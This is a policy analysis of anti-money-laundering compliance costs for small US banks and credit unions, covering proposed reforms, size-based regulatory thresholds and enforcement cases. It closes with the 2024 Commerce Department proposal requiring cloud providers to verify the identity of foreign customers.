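That sounds like a large saving, but reports are a small part of the cost. In GAO's case studies, CTRs took about 3 percent of AML spending and SARs about 25 percent, of which only about 7 percent went on completing and filing them. The saving from doubling both thresholds is therefore roughly:

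- CTRs: 0.65 × 3% = 1.95% of AML cost
- SARs: 0.21 × 7% × 25% = 0.37% of AML cost

Together that is about 2.3 percent. Small community bank A, which spent $42,856 on AML compliance in 2018, would have saved about $1,000.

The estimate assumes that a higher SAR threshold saves only the paperwork. A bank usually has to look into an alert before it knows how much money is involved, so most of the monitoring would remain. If monitoring and investigation also fell by 21 percent, the total saving would be about 7 percent, a reasonable upper limit. Alerts about split cash deposits would probably become rarer if the CTR threshold were $20,000, because a customer with $15,000 in cash would no longer have a reason to deposit it in two parts. But SARs on split deposits were already the cheapest in GAO's sample.

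Law enforcement agencies told GAO they were generally concerned that losing financial intelligence would harm their investigations. They would lose almost two-thirds of the cash reports, and the saving would be a few percent at most.

Congress is considering a bigger increase through the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, which would give the Treasury 180 days to raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and require it to update the figure every five years. The bill would also raise SAR thresholds. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026, according to the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA, 2026), which supports it. The committee then sent an amended version to the full House. Neither threshold had changed by September, when *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported Treasury Secretary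 Scott Bessent as saying that the department was considering higher ones. Bessent also said the Treasury might take into account how long a bank has known a customer. That could matter more to a community bank than higher thresholds, since it might reduce monitoring of long-standing customers, but the Treasury has not yet proposed it in enough detail to estimate the savings.

The bill's sponsor, Barry Loudermilk, expects it to reduce the compliance burden by 60 to 80 percent (Office of Rep. Loudermilk, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*), far more than GAO's figures support. If the bill ended every CTR and all the work of completing and filing SARs, an average institution in GAO's sample would save less than 5 percent of its AML cost. Ending all the monitoring behind the SARs as well would save 28 percent. Loudermilk's figure may come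 from the number of CTRs, which could plausibly fall by 60 to 80 percent.

### Shared staff and services

Sharing fixed costs between institutions is a more promising way to reduce them. In October 2018, federal regulators issued a joint statement that let small banks and credit unions work together on AML training, testing their programmes and writing their policies. Each institution stayed fully responsible for its own compliance.

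More than a year after the statement, only a handful of banks had pooled compliance resources, according to American Banker's *Banks try pooling resources to help defray AML costs*. Tom Fraser, who ran First Mutual Holding in Ohio, said that before the statement other banks had been reluctant to collaborate with his on compliance because the penalties for BSA violations were so stringent. The statement did not remove that worry altogether, since a bank is still responsible for a shared employee's mistakes. Thomas Fite, the head of Indiana's banking regulator, had seen no real change in banks' behaviour. He suspected that two banks were too few to make an arrangement worthwhile, but thought six to eight might be enough.

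James Sills, the chief executive of a $267 million bank in North Carolina, estimated that sharing could cut compliance costs by 30 to 50 percent a year. Sills chaired the state bankers' association committee that was promoting the idea, and no pilot had yet tested it. The cost figures for small community bank A give a way to check the claim. Its fixed items (controls, testing, list searches and software) came to $18,998, or 44 percent of its total. If k similar banks share those items perfectly and split the bill equally, each saves

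(1 − 1/k) × 44%

of its AML cost. Two banks would save 22 percent each and six would save 37 percent, so the lower half of Sills's range is within reach. No number of partners could bring the saving to 50 percent unless they shared some of the variable work too, such as investigating alerts.

However, more than four-fifths of that fixed cost was software, which the banks would have to buy jointly. Controls and testing, which are closer to what the regulators' statement described, cost the bank only $2,697. If six banks split that sum, each would save about 5 percent, and probably less, because an auditor would still have to look at the records of all six. The formula also leaves out the cost of setting up the arrangement. The North Carolina association had a briefing in Washington, hired a consultant and planned a survey of its members before it could design a pilot.

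American Banker found the clearest savings at First Mutual itself, which was sharing risk, audit and compliance work with two smaller savings institutions it had agreed to acquire, one in Cincinnati and one in Paris, Kentucky. Fraser said that being able to spread AML compliance over a larger organisation had helped to secure both deals. The two institutions reduced their fixed costs, but they did so by joining a bigger group, which relief for small banks is usually meant to prevent. The deals are also a rare concrete case of AML costs playing some part in a decision to sell.

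### Lighter examinations

Bank staff spend time preparing for examinations and doing extra work all year to avoid criticism from examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has gone furthest in trying to reduce this work. In October 2025 it replaced its fixed examination requirements for community banks with examinations tailored to each bank, as RegReport's *OCC addresses exam procedures for community banks* (2025) describes. In November it issued new AML procedures for examinations starting from 1 February 2026.

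OCC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2025) lists three changes, all of which leave the decision to the examiner:

- The examiner may rely on the bank's own independent testing where it was done well.
- The examiner may carry forward the previous findings on staff training and the BSA officer for one examination.
- The examiner may skip testing individual transactions and review summary reports instead.

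Under the OCC's *Community Bank BSA/AML Examination Procedures* (2025), an examiner could accept an auditor's work on CTRs but redo the checks on suspicious activity monitoring if the auditor had covered that area poorly. To carry earlier findings forward, the examiner must be satisfied that they were good, that testing has since turned up nothing material, and that the bank's risks, staffing and operations have not changed much. A bank with one compliance employee could lose this relief when that person leaves. Relying on audits also rewards banks that pay for a thorough one, since the examiner may redo the work if a bank buys the cheapest.

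The OCC gives no estimate of the savings from its procedures. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) called the procedures an incremental change that mostly restates the manual all federal examiners already share. Under that manual, examiners have long been supposed to fit their work to the bank's risk, yet community banks have complained for years that examiners hold them to the standards of much larger banks. Davis Polk therefore expects the effect to depend on how the OCC trains its examiners.

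The procedures also reach few small institutions. The OCC supervises only 895 of the roughly 8,600 federally supervised banks and credit unions, and the other agencies had published nothing comparable when it issued the procedures. The OCC also counts any bank with up to $30 billion in assets as a community bank, which is 120 times GAO's limit for a small bank. Much of the relief could therefore go to banks that already have full compliance departments.

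On the same day, the OCC stopped collecting an annual form that it had required of community banks since 2005. Banks used it to report their products, services, customers and locations so that the OCC could judge their money-laundering risk. Ending it saves a modest but certain fixed cost, since every community bank had to complete the form however little had changed. The OCC still expects each bank to understand its own risks. The form was also meant to help with that, so some banks may miss it.

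### Fewer repeated ownership checks

Of the recent measures, FinCEN's order of February 2026 most clearly reduced banks' work, by letting them stop checking a company's owners every time the company opened another account. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, reports FinCEN's estimate that companies and other legal entities open about 5.46 million accounts a year at the 14,554 institutions the rule covers. Before the order, each of those openings required an ownership check. The relief applies only to accounts opened by existing customers, so it saves fewer than 5.46 million checks a year.

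The 5.46 million accounts average about 375 per institution, but the number varies widely. The largest bank in GAO's sample opened more than 36,000 such accounts in 2018, while one of the small credit unions opened one. If half of the accounts are for existing customers and skipping the check saves half an hour each time, the large bank would save 9,000 hours a year, the work of four or five full-time employees. The credit union would save half an hour, and only if its one account was for an existing customer.

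The relief therefore does little for the smallest institutions, though it will help a community bank with many business customers. It also reduces only variable costs, because the bank must still have written procedures for identifying owners, train staff to follow them, and recognise when new facts call for a fresh check.

FinCEN's November proposal would make this relief permanent. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association strongly supported the February order but wanted to review the full proposal before commenting. But the proposal could also add work at banks that serve many immigrant business owners, because it would end the use of individual taxpayer identification numbers.

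Banks had hoped to use FinCEN's ownership database for their own checks, as Sanneh (2026) explains in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, but in August 2026 FinCEN decided to exempt American companies from reporting their owners. A shared database might have suited small banks particularly well, because the government would have paid the fixed cost of building it and each bank would only have needed to look companies up. Each bank must now keep collecting the same information itself.

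### FinCEN's proposal on compliance programmes

The most ambitious measure is still a proposal. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules for the compliance programmes of every type of firm it covers. Three of the banking agencies proposed matching rules for the institutions they supervise, according to K2 Integrity (2026), a consultancy. The four required parts of a programme would stay, but FinCEN wants firms to move effort from low-risk to high-risk customers and wants programmes judged by whether they work.

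FinCEN (2026) distinguishes between establishing a proper programme, which includes assessing the bank's risks and putting all the required parts in place, and carrying it out. A bank that has established a proper programme would face enforcement or serious supervisory action only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking such action, generally with 30 days' notice.

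A bank may document every harmless alert, or keep reviewing customers it has no doubts about, only in case an examiner asks. Surveys miss the cost of this work. FinCEN hopes that protection from penalties for isolated mistakes will let banks drop it. Small banks have withdrawn from the counties most exposed to drug money since enforcement became tougher, so that reassurance could be worth more to them than any saving on paperwork. But the protection would not cover a bank whose programme lacks a required part, and a bank with one part-time compliance employee is more likely to have such a gap.

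The proposal would also create work, because each firm would have to document a risk assessment that considers the government's national AML priorities, which include corruption, cybercrime, fraud and drug trafficking. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes FinCEN's warning that superficial treatment of these priorities will not be enough. Firms would have to explain why a given priority does or does not matter to their business.

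Assessing a bank's risks against the national anti-money-laundering priorities is close to a fixed cost. The current list, from 2021, has eight priorities. If a small bank spent two hours on each, at $50 an hour, the work would cost $800. Small community bank A spent $388 on all its internal controls in 2018, and the extra $800 would cancel most of what it would save if both reporting thresholds doubled. A very large bank would need a longer analysis, but it already has full-time staff for this kind of work. Some small banks already assess their risks thoroughly and would need to add little.

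#### What FinCEN expects it to cost

FinCEN concluded that the net cost to firms was not clearly distinguishable from zero, because savings on low-value work might offset the cost of the new assessments. It expects its own spending to rise by $6.2 million in the first year.

FinCEN acknowledged that the rule "may have a significant economic impact" on a substantial number of small firms in some industries, and it asked for evidence on how many would face costs and how large those costs would be. It expects small firms to benefit over the long term and does not expect substantial new requirements for those that already have effective programmes.

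FinCEN counts 98 percent of the 368,760 firms covered as small. That figure is a poor guide to banks, because 307,212 of the firms are agents of money services businesses, and FinCEN assumed that all of these agents were small. About 65 percent of banks and credit unions with a federal supervisor are small, using limits of $850 million in assets for most banks and $100 million for credit unions.

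FinCEN also estimated that banks and credit unions now spend a median of $414,300 a year each, and an average, weighted by size, of $598,700. Multiplying these figures by the 8,988 institutions it counts gives FinCEN's range for the total, $3.7 billion to $5.4 billion. GAO's cost shares also imply a total in the single-digit billions, but the two estimates are hardly independent, since FinCEN drew on GAO's study and the St. Louis Fed's. Neither the median nor the average describes a typical small bank. Eight of the 11 institutions GAO studied spent less than $240,000, and five of them spent less than $82,000.

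FinCEN's estimate that the rule would add no paperwork may be too low. It also estimates that the firms whose paperwork it tracks itself need only one hour a year to maintain and update a written AML programme. The nine smaller institutions in GAO's study spent an average of about $1,800 a year on updating their procedures and assessing their risks, which is more than 14 hours of staff time at FinCEN's rate of $124.58 an hour. The two figures don't cover identical tasks, but if FinCEN starts from one hour, it is likely to underestimate what a change to the programme costs.

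#### Objections from firms

When FinCEN first suggested a rule of this kind in 2020, many commenters were concerned about the added burden, especially the work of building national priorities into their programmes. Some who responded to a 2024 version said they would need two years or more to update their systems and train staff.

FinCEN considered giving small firms 12 more months to comply than the 12 that every firm would get. It reasoned that small firms do more of their compliance work by hand and buy more of their technology and training from outside, so they might have to renegotiate contracts to get a programme that fits their own risks. But a more flexible rule might also let many of them cut back on compliance work, and a delay would then only postpone that benefit. FinCEN could not tell which effect would be larger and decided against the extra time.

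FinCEN also rejected a more detailed definition of an effective programme. It recognised that more detail would tell firms what examiners expect and could help them spend their money well, but feared that it would leave firms less room to fit programmes to their size and would encourage programmes that exist mainly on paper. This choice matters more to small banks than the timetable does. A large bank can pay lawyers to work out what "effective" means for its business and can defend the answer to an examiner, but a small bank may find a checklist cheaper, even one that includes some steps it doesn't need.

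Comments on the proposed rule closed on 9 June. It was still not final on 10 September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on preparing for it.

### Simplified duties abroad

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) revised its standards in February 2025. Countries could already permit simpler checks where risks were lower, but FATF now asks them to allow and encourage such checks, and it calls for controls "proportionate" to the risk. FATF made the change mainly to help people whom strict checks had shut out of banking. It may also lower costs for small institutions, but only where their customers are low-risk and national law permits simpler checks.

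On 1 July 2026, Australia extended AML duties to tens of thousands of businesses in law, accounting, real estate and several other professions. Many have only a few staff and had never had a compliance programme, so the country's AML regulator, AUSTRAC, published starter kits for small firms in these professions. Each kit contains a ready-made risk assessment, policies and forms, which the firm adapts to its own business.

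A kit takes the opposite approach from FinCEN's flexible standard. The regulator drafts a programme once for every small firm to use, so the cost of design hardly rises with the number of firms. The saving should be greatest in the first year, when a firm would otherwise write a programme from scratch or pay a consultant to do it. After that, the saving is probably modest. If Australian firms resemble the smaller institutions in GAO's study, they spend about $1,800 a year keeping procedures up to date and several times as much on an outside audit, which no template can replace. They must also still identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. A kit also carries the risk that worried FinCEN, which is that a firm can fill in the forms without thinking about who its customers are.

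### Which savings narrow the gap

| Measure | Main cost it reduces | Type of cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher reporting thresholds | Completing and filing reports | Variable | Bill in the House; Treasury considering it |
| Shared staff and services | Testing, training, policies, perhaps software | Fixed | Allowed since 2018; little used at first |
| Lighter OCC examinations | Staff time spent on examinations | Mostly fixed | In force since February |
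| End of the OCC's annual risk form | Completing the form | Fixed | In force since November 2025 |
| Fewer ownership checks | Checks on existing business customers | Variable | In force; permanent rule proposed |
| FinCEN's programme rule | Low-value monitoring and record-keeping | Variable, with some new fixed cost | Proposed |
| Australian starter kits | Designing a programme | Fixed | In use |

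Relief that helps every bank can still leave small ones at a greater relative disadvantage, depending on which type of cost it reduces. At small community bank A, fixed AML costs were 0.58 percent of noninterest expense and variable costs were 0.72 percent. At GAO's "large bank" they were 0.15 and 0.55 percent. In total, AML costs took up about 1.9 times as large a share of noninterest expense at the small bank.

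If a reform halved variable costs at both banks, the small one would spend 0.94 percent and the large one about 0.43 percent. Both would spend less than before, but the ratio of the small bank's burden to the large bank's would rise to 2.2. If a reform halved fixed costs instead, the small bank would spend 1.01 percent and the large one about 0.63 percent, and the ratio would fall to 1.6. The two measures that banks' lobbyists have pressed for most visibly, higher thresholds and fewer ownership checks, both target variable costs.

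## Is a small institution a low-risk one?

Many small banks and credit unions carry little money-laundering risk, but size doesn't reliably indicate risk. An institution with a handful of employees can move a billion dollars a year if it takes on high-risk customers. Setting duties by size also gives firms a reason to stop growing just below the threshold.

### The case for lighter duties

A small institution usually handles less money, so a failure in its controls can do less harm. The two very large banks in GAO's sample filed 97 percent of the sample's suspicious activity reports (10,469 of 10,775). Staff at a small bank may also know most customers by sight and notice odd behaviour before software would.

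Small banks tend to offer simple products too. GAO found that at least three of the 11 institutions it studied sold cashier's cheques and similar instruments only to existing account holders, so they did not have to check strangers' identities. It estimated from a separate national survey that only 22 to 43 percent of banks had accounts for money transmitters in 2014 to 2016.

The argument from volume is sound, but it doesn't show that a dollar in a small bank is less likely to be illicit. Small community bank A filed between 5 and 10 suspicious activity reports per $100 million of assets, and small community bank B filed 1 or 2. Very large bank B filed 7 to 13, and very large bank A filed fewer than 4. These rates show no clear pattern by size, though a bank that monitors poorly will also file fewer reports.

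Knowing a customer well is also not much help if nobody at the bank is willing to suspect them. FinCEN fined First National Community Bank of Dunmore, Pennsylvania, $1.5 million for failing to report transactions linked to a judicial corruption scheme that ran for more than five years. Courts later convicted two Pennsylvania judges.

### Two credit unions of the same size

GAO's sample included two credit unions with $101 million to $200 million in assets and 26 to 50 employees each. Credit union A served money services businesses, such as cheque cashers.

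| 2018 | Large credit union A | Large credit union B |
|---|---|---|
| Currency transaction reports | 17,691 | 42 |
| Suspicious activity reports | 49 | 3 |
| Cost of reporting | $104,940 | $17,942 |
| Cost of independent testing | $41,696 | $1,848 |
| Total AML cost | $237,134 | $72,836 |

Each currency transaction report covers more than $10,000 in cash, so credit union A reported at least $177 million in cash transactions, more than its total assets. It filed 13 times as many of these reports as GAO's "large bank", which had over $1 billion in assets.

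None of this suggests that credit union A did anything wrong. Its customers' trade is lawful, and the reports show that it was monitoring them. But a rule based on assets would put both credit unions in the same tier, so lighter duties for that tier would relax the checks on credit union A's customers as well as credit union B's.

### A billion dollars through five employees

North Dade Community Development Federal Credit Union, in Miami Gardens, Florida, was far smaller than either. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2014) describes an institution with one branch, five employees and $4.1 million in assets. Only local organisations and people who lived, worked or worshipped in the area could join. Yet in 2013, money services businesses sent $1.01 billion in wire transfers through it and deposited $984.4 million in cheques by scanning them remotely. Each sum was at least 240 times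 the credit union's assets.

Such large flows fit on such a small balance sheet because assets measure what an institution holds at one moment, while payments pass through:

average balance = yearly flow × days held / 365

If each of those cheque deposits stayed for one day, the average balance would be $984.4 million × 1/365, or $2.7 million.

In December 2009, North Dade signed a contract with a vendor that was itself a money services business. By December 2012, the vendor had brought in 56 others, all outside the credit union's permitted area and many in the Middle East and Central America. At one point they supplied 90 percent of the credit union's annual revenue. North Dade relied on the vendor to check these firms and never verified the results. One man had links to more than 60 percent of the businesses that banked there, and his cash withdrawals led to 2,036 currency transaction reports.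 The credit union never identified him as a possible high risk.

North Dade's supervisor, the National Credit Union Administration, told it in 2010 to make sure that the money services businesses it served were eligible to join, but did not issue a cease-and-desist order until September 2013. FinCEN (2014) announced a $300,000 penalty in November 2014, equal to about 7 percent of the credit union's assets. The supervisor liquidated the credit union in March 2015, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recent DOJ and Regulatory Actions Against Smaller Institutions*.

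American Banker's *North Dade BSA Violations Raises Questions* quotes the general counsel of a credit union association calling this "an unusual situation". It probably was, but the economics behind it are not unusual. Credit union A's AML bill of $237,134 would have equaled nearly 6 percent of North Dade's assets. An institution that small can hardly afford proper controls for this kind of business, although the fees may be enough to keep it open.

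### First Bank of Delaware

First Bank of Delaware had $257 million in assets, according to American Banker's *First Bank of Delaware to Cease Operations*, so it was slightly too big to meet GAO's definition of a small community bank. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2012) found that in 2010 the bank processed more than $1.4 billion through the automated clearing house, the network American banks use for direct debits and payroll. Most of this came through one customer.

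That customer was a payment processor, a firm that collects money for merchants. The Department of Justice (2012) explained that fraudulent merchants have trouble opening bank accounts, so they often go through a processor. It alleged that First Bank took money from consumers' accounts for such merchants and knew, or chose not to see, that the merchants had obtained the consumers' consent by fraud. Among merchants using one of the bank's services, more than 60 percent of payments came back unpaid. The bank also filed 46 suspicious activity reports late, covering over $1.6 billion.

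First Bank settled with FinCEN without admitting or denying the findings. The $15 million penalty was ten times its net income for 2011. In December 2011 the FDIC ordered the bank to stop offering electronic payment services and drop its money services businesses. Ağca and colleagues call the loss of its charter a "death penalty", but shareholders contributed to it by voting to dissolve the bank in October 2012. In November the bank sold some of its assets and transferred deposits to another bank, and Delaware terminated the charter, as FinCEN reported.

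These extreme cases show that a limit based on assets can miss the institutions that most need watching, though enforcement records do not indicate how common such cases are among small institutions.

### What a size limit does to growth

The best evidence on how banks respond to a size limit comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set a threshold of $10 billion in assets. Banks above it had to run annual stress tests, accept a cap on debit card fees, be supervised by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and set up a risk committee with independent directors. None of these is an AML rule, so the evidence doesn't measure the cost of AML work.

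Banks soon began to cluster just below $10 billion, as Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, showed. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used this clustering to estimate what the rules cost. A bank that stays below the line gives up some profitable growth. If it would rather do that than cross, the rules must cost it more than the growth is worth. The researchers looked for the bank that would do equally well either way. In their model, the cost of the rules as a share of profit is

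τ = 1 − (1 + ln g) / g

where g is the size that this bank would have reached without the rules, divided by the limit. They estimated that it would have reached $10.97 billion, so g is 1.097 and τ is about 0.41 percent.

A bank near its most profitable size loses little by being slightly smaller, so a modest regulatory cost can hold back its growth by several percent. The estimated cost is well below the 0.9 to 9.9 percent of profit in the surveys and industry calculations that the researchers collected, which supports the suspicion that bankers overstate their costs when asked. The estimate depends on an assumption about how bank sizes would be distributed without the rules, but banks did not cluster similarly at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules began, or at $10 billion before 2010.

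The same formula gives a rough idea of what an AML size limit might do. At the 2.2 percent share estimated from the St. Louis Fed's figures, a bank with $100 million in assets, $1 million in profit and $3 million in noninterest expense spends about $66,000 a year on AML compliance. If a rule halved that cost for banks below $100 million, crossing the line would cost $33,000, or 3.3 percent of profit. That makes g about 1.33 in the formula, so a bank that would otherwise have grown to $130 million would do better to stop at the limit. The model was built for much larger banks, and this result is only an illustration.

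Most banks wait below a limit for a while and then jump over it. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks approaching $10 billion in assets slowed their deposit growth and then crossed by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Those that crossed by acquisition bought larger and riskier banks than before. For example, Peoples Bancorp of Ohio, which had stayed just below $10 billion, announced a purchase in September 2026 that would take it to $14 billion, according to Reosti (2026), in *Ohio bank makes deal to blow past $10 billion-asset mark*.

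Researchers disagree about whether borrowers suffer while banks wait below the Dodd–Frank size thresholds. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found slower loan growth at banks just below the thresholds, while Ballew and colleagues found that such banks cut back on securities rather than loans.

The evidence of harm is clearer for small banks. In 1995, regulators introduced a simpler Community Reinvestment Act evaluation for banks below $250 million. Banks clustered under that line from 1996 to 2004 but not before the reform, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022). In the full paper, Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022) found that banks near the line slowed their property and business lending and rejected more loan applications in poorer areas. Other banks did not make up the difference.

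Raising requirements in several small steps may distort banks' growth less than raising them in one large step, but it does not remove the distortion. In 2019, regulators replaced a single $50 billion threshold for large banks with four categories, each adding a few rules. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang) found less clustering of banks below $50 billion afterwards, but some new clustering below $100 billion and $250 billion.

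### Do criminals seek out the less supervised firm?

Money launderers may plausibly be moving from larger institutions to smaller ones, but there is little direct evidence of it. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, wrote after North Dade's liquidation that this was happening. The firm was interpreting enforcement cases rather than measuring the shift, and firms that advise banks on compliance have a reason to stress the danger.

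The individual cases are consistent with the idea. Most of the institutions GAO studied turned away money services businesses, which then had to find an institution that would accept them, such as credit union A. North Dade's vendor placed 56 of these businesses there, although North Dade had not appointed a compliance officer. But FinCEN did not explain in its order why the vendor chose North Dade, and most businesses that large banks refuse are not criminal.

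The broadest data, however, suggest that small banks are lower-risk. Ağca and colleagues found that after enforcement became tougher in 2012, business in the counties most exposed to drug money moved from small banks to large ones. They found no effect on local crime. Their study does not settle the question, because the small banks still had the same duties as large ones and had become more afraid of breaking them. Lighter duties could instead move business to small banks.

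A proper test would need a reform that relaxed duties for only some firms and a measure of criminal money that did not depend on those firms' own reports. A firm that attracted launderers but stopped looking for them would file fewer reports, and so would appear safer if judged by them.

### Size, activity and customer type

Regulators could base an institution's duties on its size, its activities or its customers. The costs in the table are rough judgements.

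| Basis | Information needed | Cost to administer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total assets, which banks already report | Very low | Misses money that passes through quickly |
| Activity | Yearly totals for cash, wires and other payments | Low to moderate | Cannot tell lawful volume from criminal volume |
| Customer type | Reliable records of who the customers are | High | Depends on the checks that weak firms do badly |

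The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* notes that a single size criterion is objective and transparent, although it can create "cliff" effects. Such a criterion works well if size tracks risk, but it would have put both North Dade and credit union A in the lightest tier.

A limit on activity would have caught North Dade at once. FinCEN already receives the currency transaction reports, and banks must keep records of larger funds transfers, so much of the information exists. The main extra cost would be adding up the totals and checking them. First Bank of Delaware would have been harder to catch this way, because its clearing-house payments were about five times its assets, which may not look unusual at a bank that handles ordinary wages and bills. The warning signs there were the kind of customer and the share of payments that were returned.

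Customer type is closest to the risk but hardest to verify. North Dade's contract treated the vendor as its customer and the 56 firms behind it as the vendor's clients, so if asked how many money services businesses it served, North Dade might have reported one. An examiner would have had to read the files to find the 56 firms. Heavier duties for a whole category of customer also encourage banks to refuse everyone in it, including the honest majority.

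Regulators can combine these tests, as they did in September 2026 when they let more banks go 18 months between examinations instead of 12. Gayed (2026), in *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not*, explains that a bank must have less than $6 billion in assets and also pass tests of its capital, management, enforcement record and supervisory ratings. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*, reports that as many as 188 more banks may qualify. Examiners generally review AML compliance on the same visits. None of the tests directly measures payment volumes or customer types, so a well-rated bank could take on a large payment processor soon after one examination and not be examined again for up to 18 months.

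## What customer checks are asked of cloud providers, and at what cost?

Only one US rule in force makes data centres investigate their cloud customers, and it is narrow. Since 19 November 2026, data centres abroad that use advanced American chips have had to find out whether companies from China or a few other countries are behind the customers renting those chips. A much broader proposal from January 2024 would make every American provider of cloud infrastructure check customers' identities through a programme like a bank's, but it seems to have stalled.

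### The 2024 proposal

The proposal began as a measure against foreign hackers, who were renting American servers to steal data or spy, then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to make providers verify the identity of foreign customers. A second order, in October 2023, added duties covering foreign resellers and the training of large AI models. The Department combined the two in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls.

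The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents processing power, storage or networks and runs its chosen software on them. That includes virtual servers, whole machines rented to a single customer, and free trials. The proposal also covers some services not usually called cloud computing, such as proxy services and networks that deliver web content. American resellers count as providers, but the foreign subsidiaries of American providers do not.

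The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared the programme required of cloud providers with the one banks have long had. The two are similar, but the cloud version is less demanding in several ways.

| | Banks | 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives their details | Every customer | Every customer |
| Whose identity the firm verifies | Every customer | Foreign customers and foreign owners |
| Owners of a company | Anyone with 25% or more, plus one person in control | Anyone with 25% or more, plus anyone with "substantial control" |
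| How long the firm keeps identity records | Five years after the account closes | Two years after the account closes or was last used |
| Regular reports to the government | Suspicious activity and large cash transactions | Large AI training runs by foreign customers, and a yearly certification |
| Independent testing | Required | The Department asked whether to require it |

Suppose a games studio in Poland wants to rent servers from an American provider. Two founders own 45 percent each and an investor owns the other 10 percent. The provider would collect the studio's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, along with the internet addresses from which it uses the account. It would collect the same details for both founders and verify their identities. The provider would not have to check the investor unless they had substantial control of the studio.

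The provider could choose its own methods, with or without documents, as long as they gave it a reasonable belief that it knew who each person was. It would also need procedures for customers it could not verify, including when to refuse them or close their accounts, and how to help honest customers who failed the check by mistake. The Department left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome.

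An American studio with the same ownership structure would only have to give its details, unless one of its owners was foreign. This would save a provider with mostly American customers a great deal of work, but a hacker abroad could claim to be American, and the provider would have to recognise the lie from details it had not verified. The Department asked for comments on whether the required details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. If they are not, providers would have to verify some Americans too and would save less work.

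Free trials are also awkward, because a provider would have to pay for checks on foreign users before they had paid it anything. The banks and credit unions that GAO studied spent an average of $15 on due diligence for each new account, though automated checks on a cloud customer may well cost less.

#### Programmes, resellers and AI training

Each provider would have to put its programme in writing, make it available for inspection, and review and update it every year. It would then certify to the Department that the programme complied with the rule, and report how many times that year it had failed to verify a foreign customer and what it did each time.

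An American reseller would need its own programme, though it could adopt its supplier's by agreement. That could spare a small reseller most of the cost of designing one, much as Australia's starter kits do for small law firms and estate agents. The reseller would still have to check its own customers.

The Department cannot directly regulate foreign resellers, so the proposal would make American providers responsible for them. A provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran an adequate programme, and would have to produce a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request from the Department. If there was evidence that a reseller had failed to run its programme, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. North Dade, the Florida credit union that let a vendor check 56 money services businesses, shows why a regulator might want this. It also shows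 that a provider that takes the duty seriously has to review its resellers' work as well as file their paperwork, which adds to the cost.

The AI duty would require a provider to tell the Department when it knew that a foreign customer was using, or could use, its service to train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would give the customer's details and disclose the existence of the training run. A provider that had reason to know would also have to report, so it could not avoid the duty by declining to look. The Department planned to set the technical conditions for a reportable model later, perhaps including a minimum amount of computing power. Until it did, no provider could estimate how many reports it would file.

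Breaking the rules could bring civil or criminal penalties. The Department could also order providers to ban or restrict accounts from a particular foreign country or person linked to cyberattacks.

#### The exemption

A provider could get an exemption from the identity programme by showing that it already followed good security practice to deter abuse. It would apply in writing, and the Commerce Secretary would decide after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. The Commerce Department had not decided which practices would qualify and asked for suggestions, giving better logs of events on a provider's systems as an example.

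The exemption rewards providers for results instead of paperwork, which is sensible if good security keeps attackers out, but it seems less likely to help small firms. The application costs roughly the same for a provider with 200 customers as for one with two million, and a large provider is more likely to have the security team whose work the application describes.

#### Where the proposal stands

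Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the Department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. That order was the basis for the AI training reports and the explicit duty to supervise foreign resellers. The identity checks are based on the 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect, so the Department could still finalize that part. The November 2026 rule does not do so, because it amends the export control regulations and the 2024 proposal would change a separate part of the Department's rules.

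### How many providers would pay

The Department estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers a core group of infrastructure providers operating in the United States, and applies if they sell everything directly to customers. The upper figure adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers from 2020 Census Bureau data. The Department said that most of those resellers probably do not sell cloud infrastructure, but it included them all because any of them might.

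The estimated number of firms varies too widely to support a useful national total. If compliance cost each firm $10,000, the total would range from $250,000 to $18.4 million. Even the upper figure could be too low, because the proposal's broad definition would cover small hosting companies that own their servers. These companies are not telecommunications resellers, so neither count includes them unless they belong to the core group of 25.

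The Department found that 1,791 of the 1,812 resellers, or 99 percent, are small, meaning they have 500 or fewer employees. That limit includes firms far larger than the small banks in GAO's study, all of which had fewer than 100 employees, so the figure is little help in estimating how many resellers would have to run a programme with one or two people. The Department asked separately whether small resellers would find it harder to develop a programme.

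#### What commenters said about the cost

In September 2021, before drafting the proposal, the Department asked the public how to carry out the first order. It received 21 comments. Most commenters who addressed the burden said that any new requirement would impose one, and they worried that the cost would be substantial. The Department accepted that at least some providers would face compliance costs.

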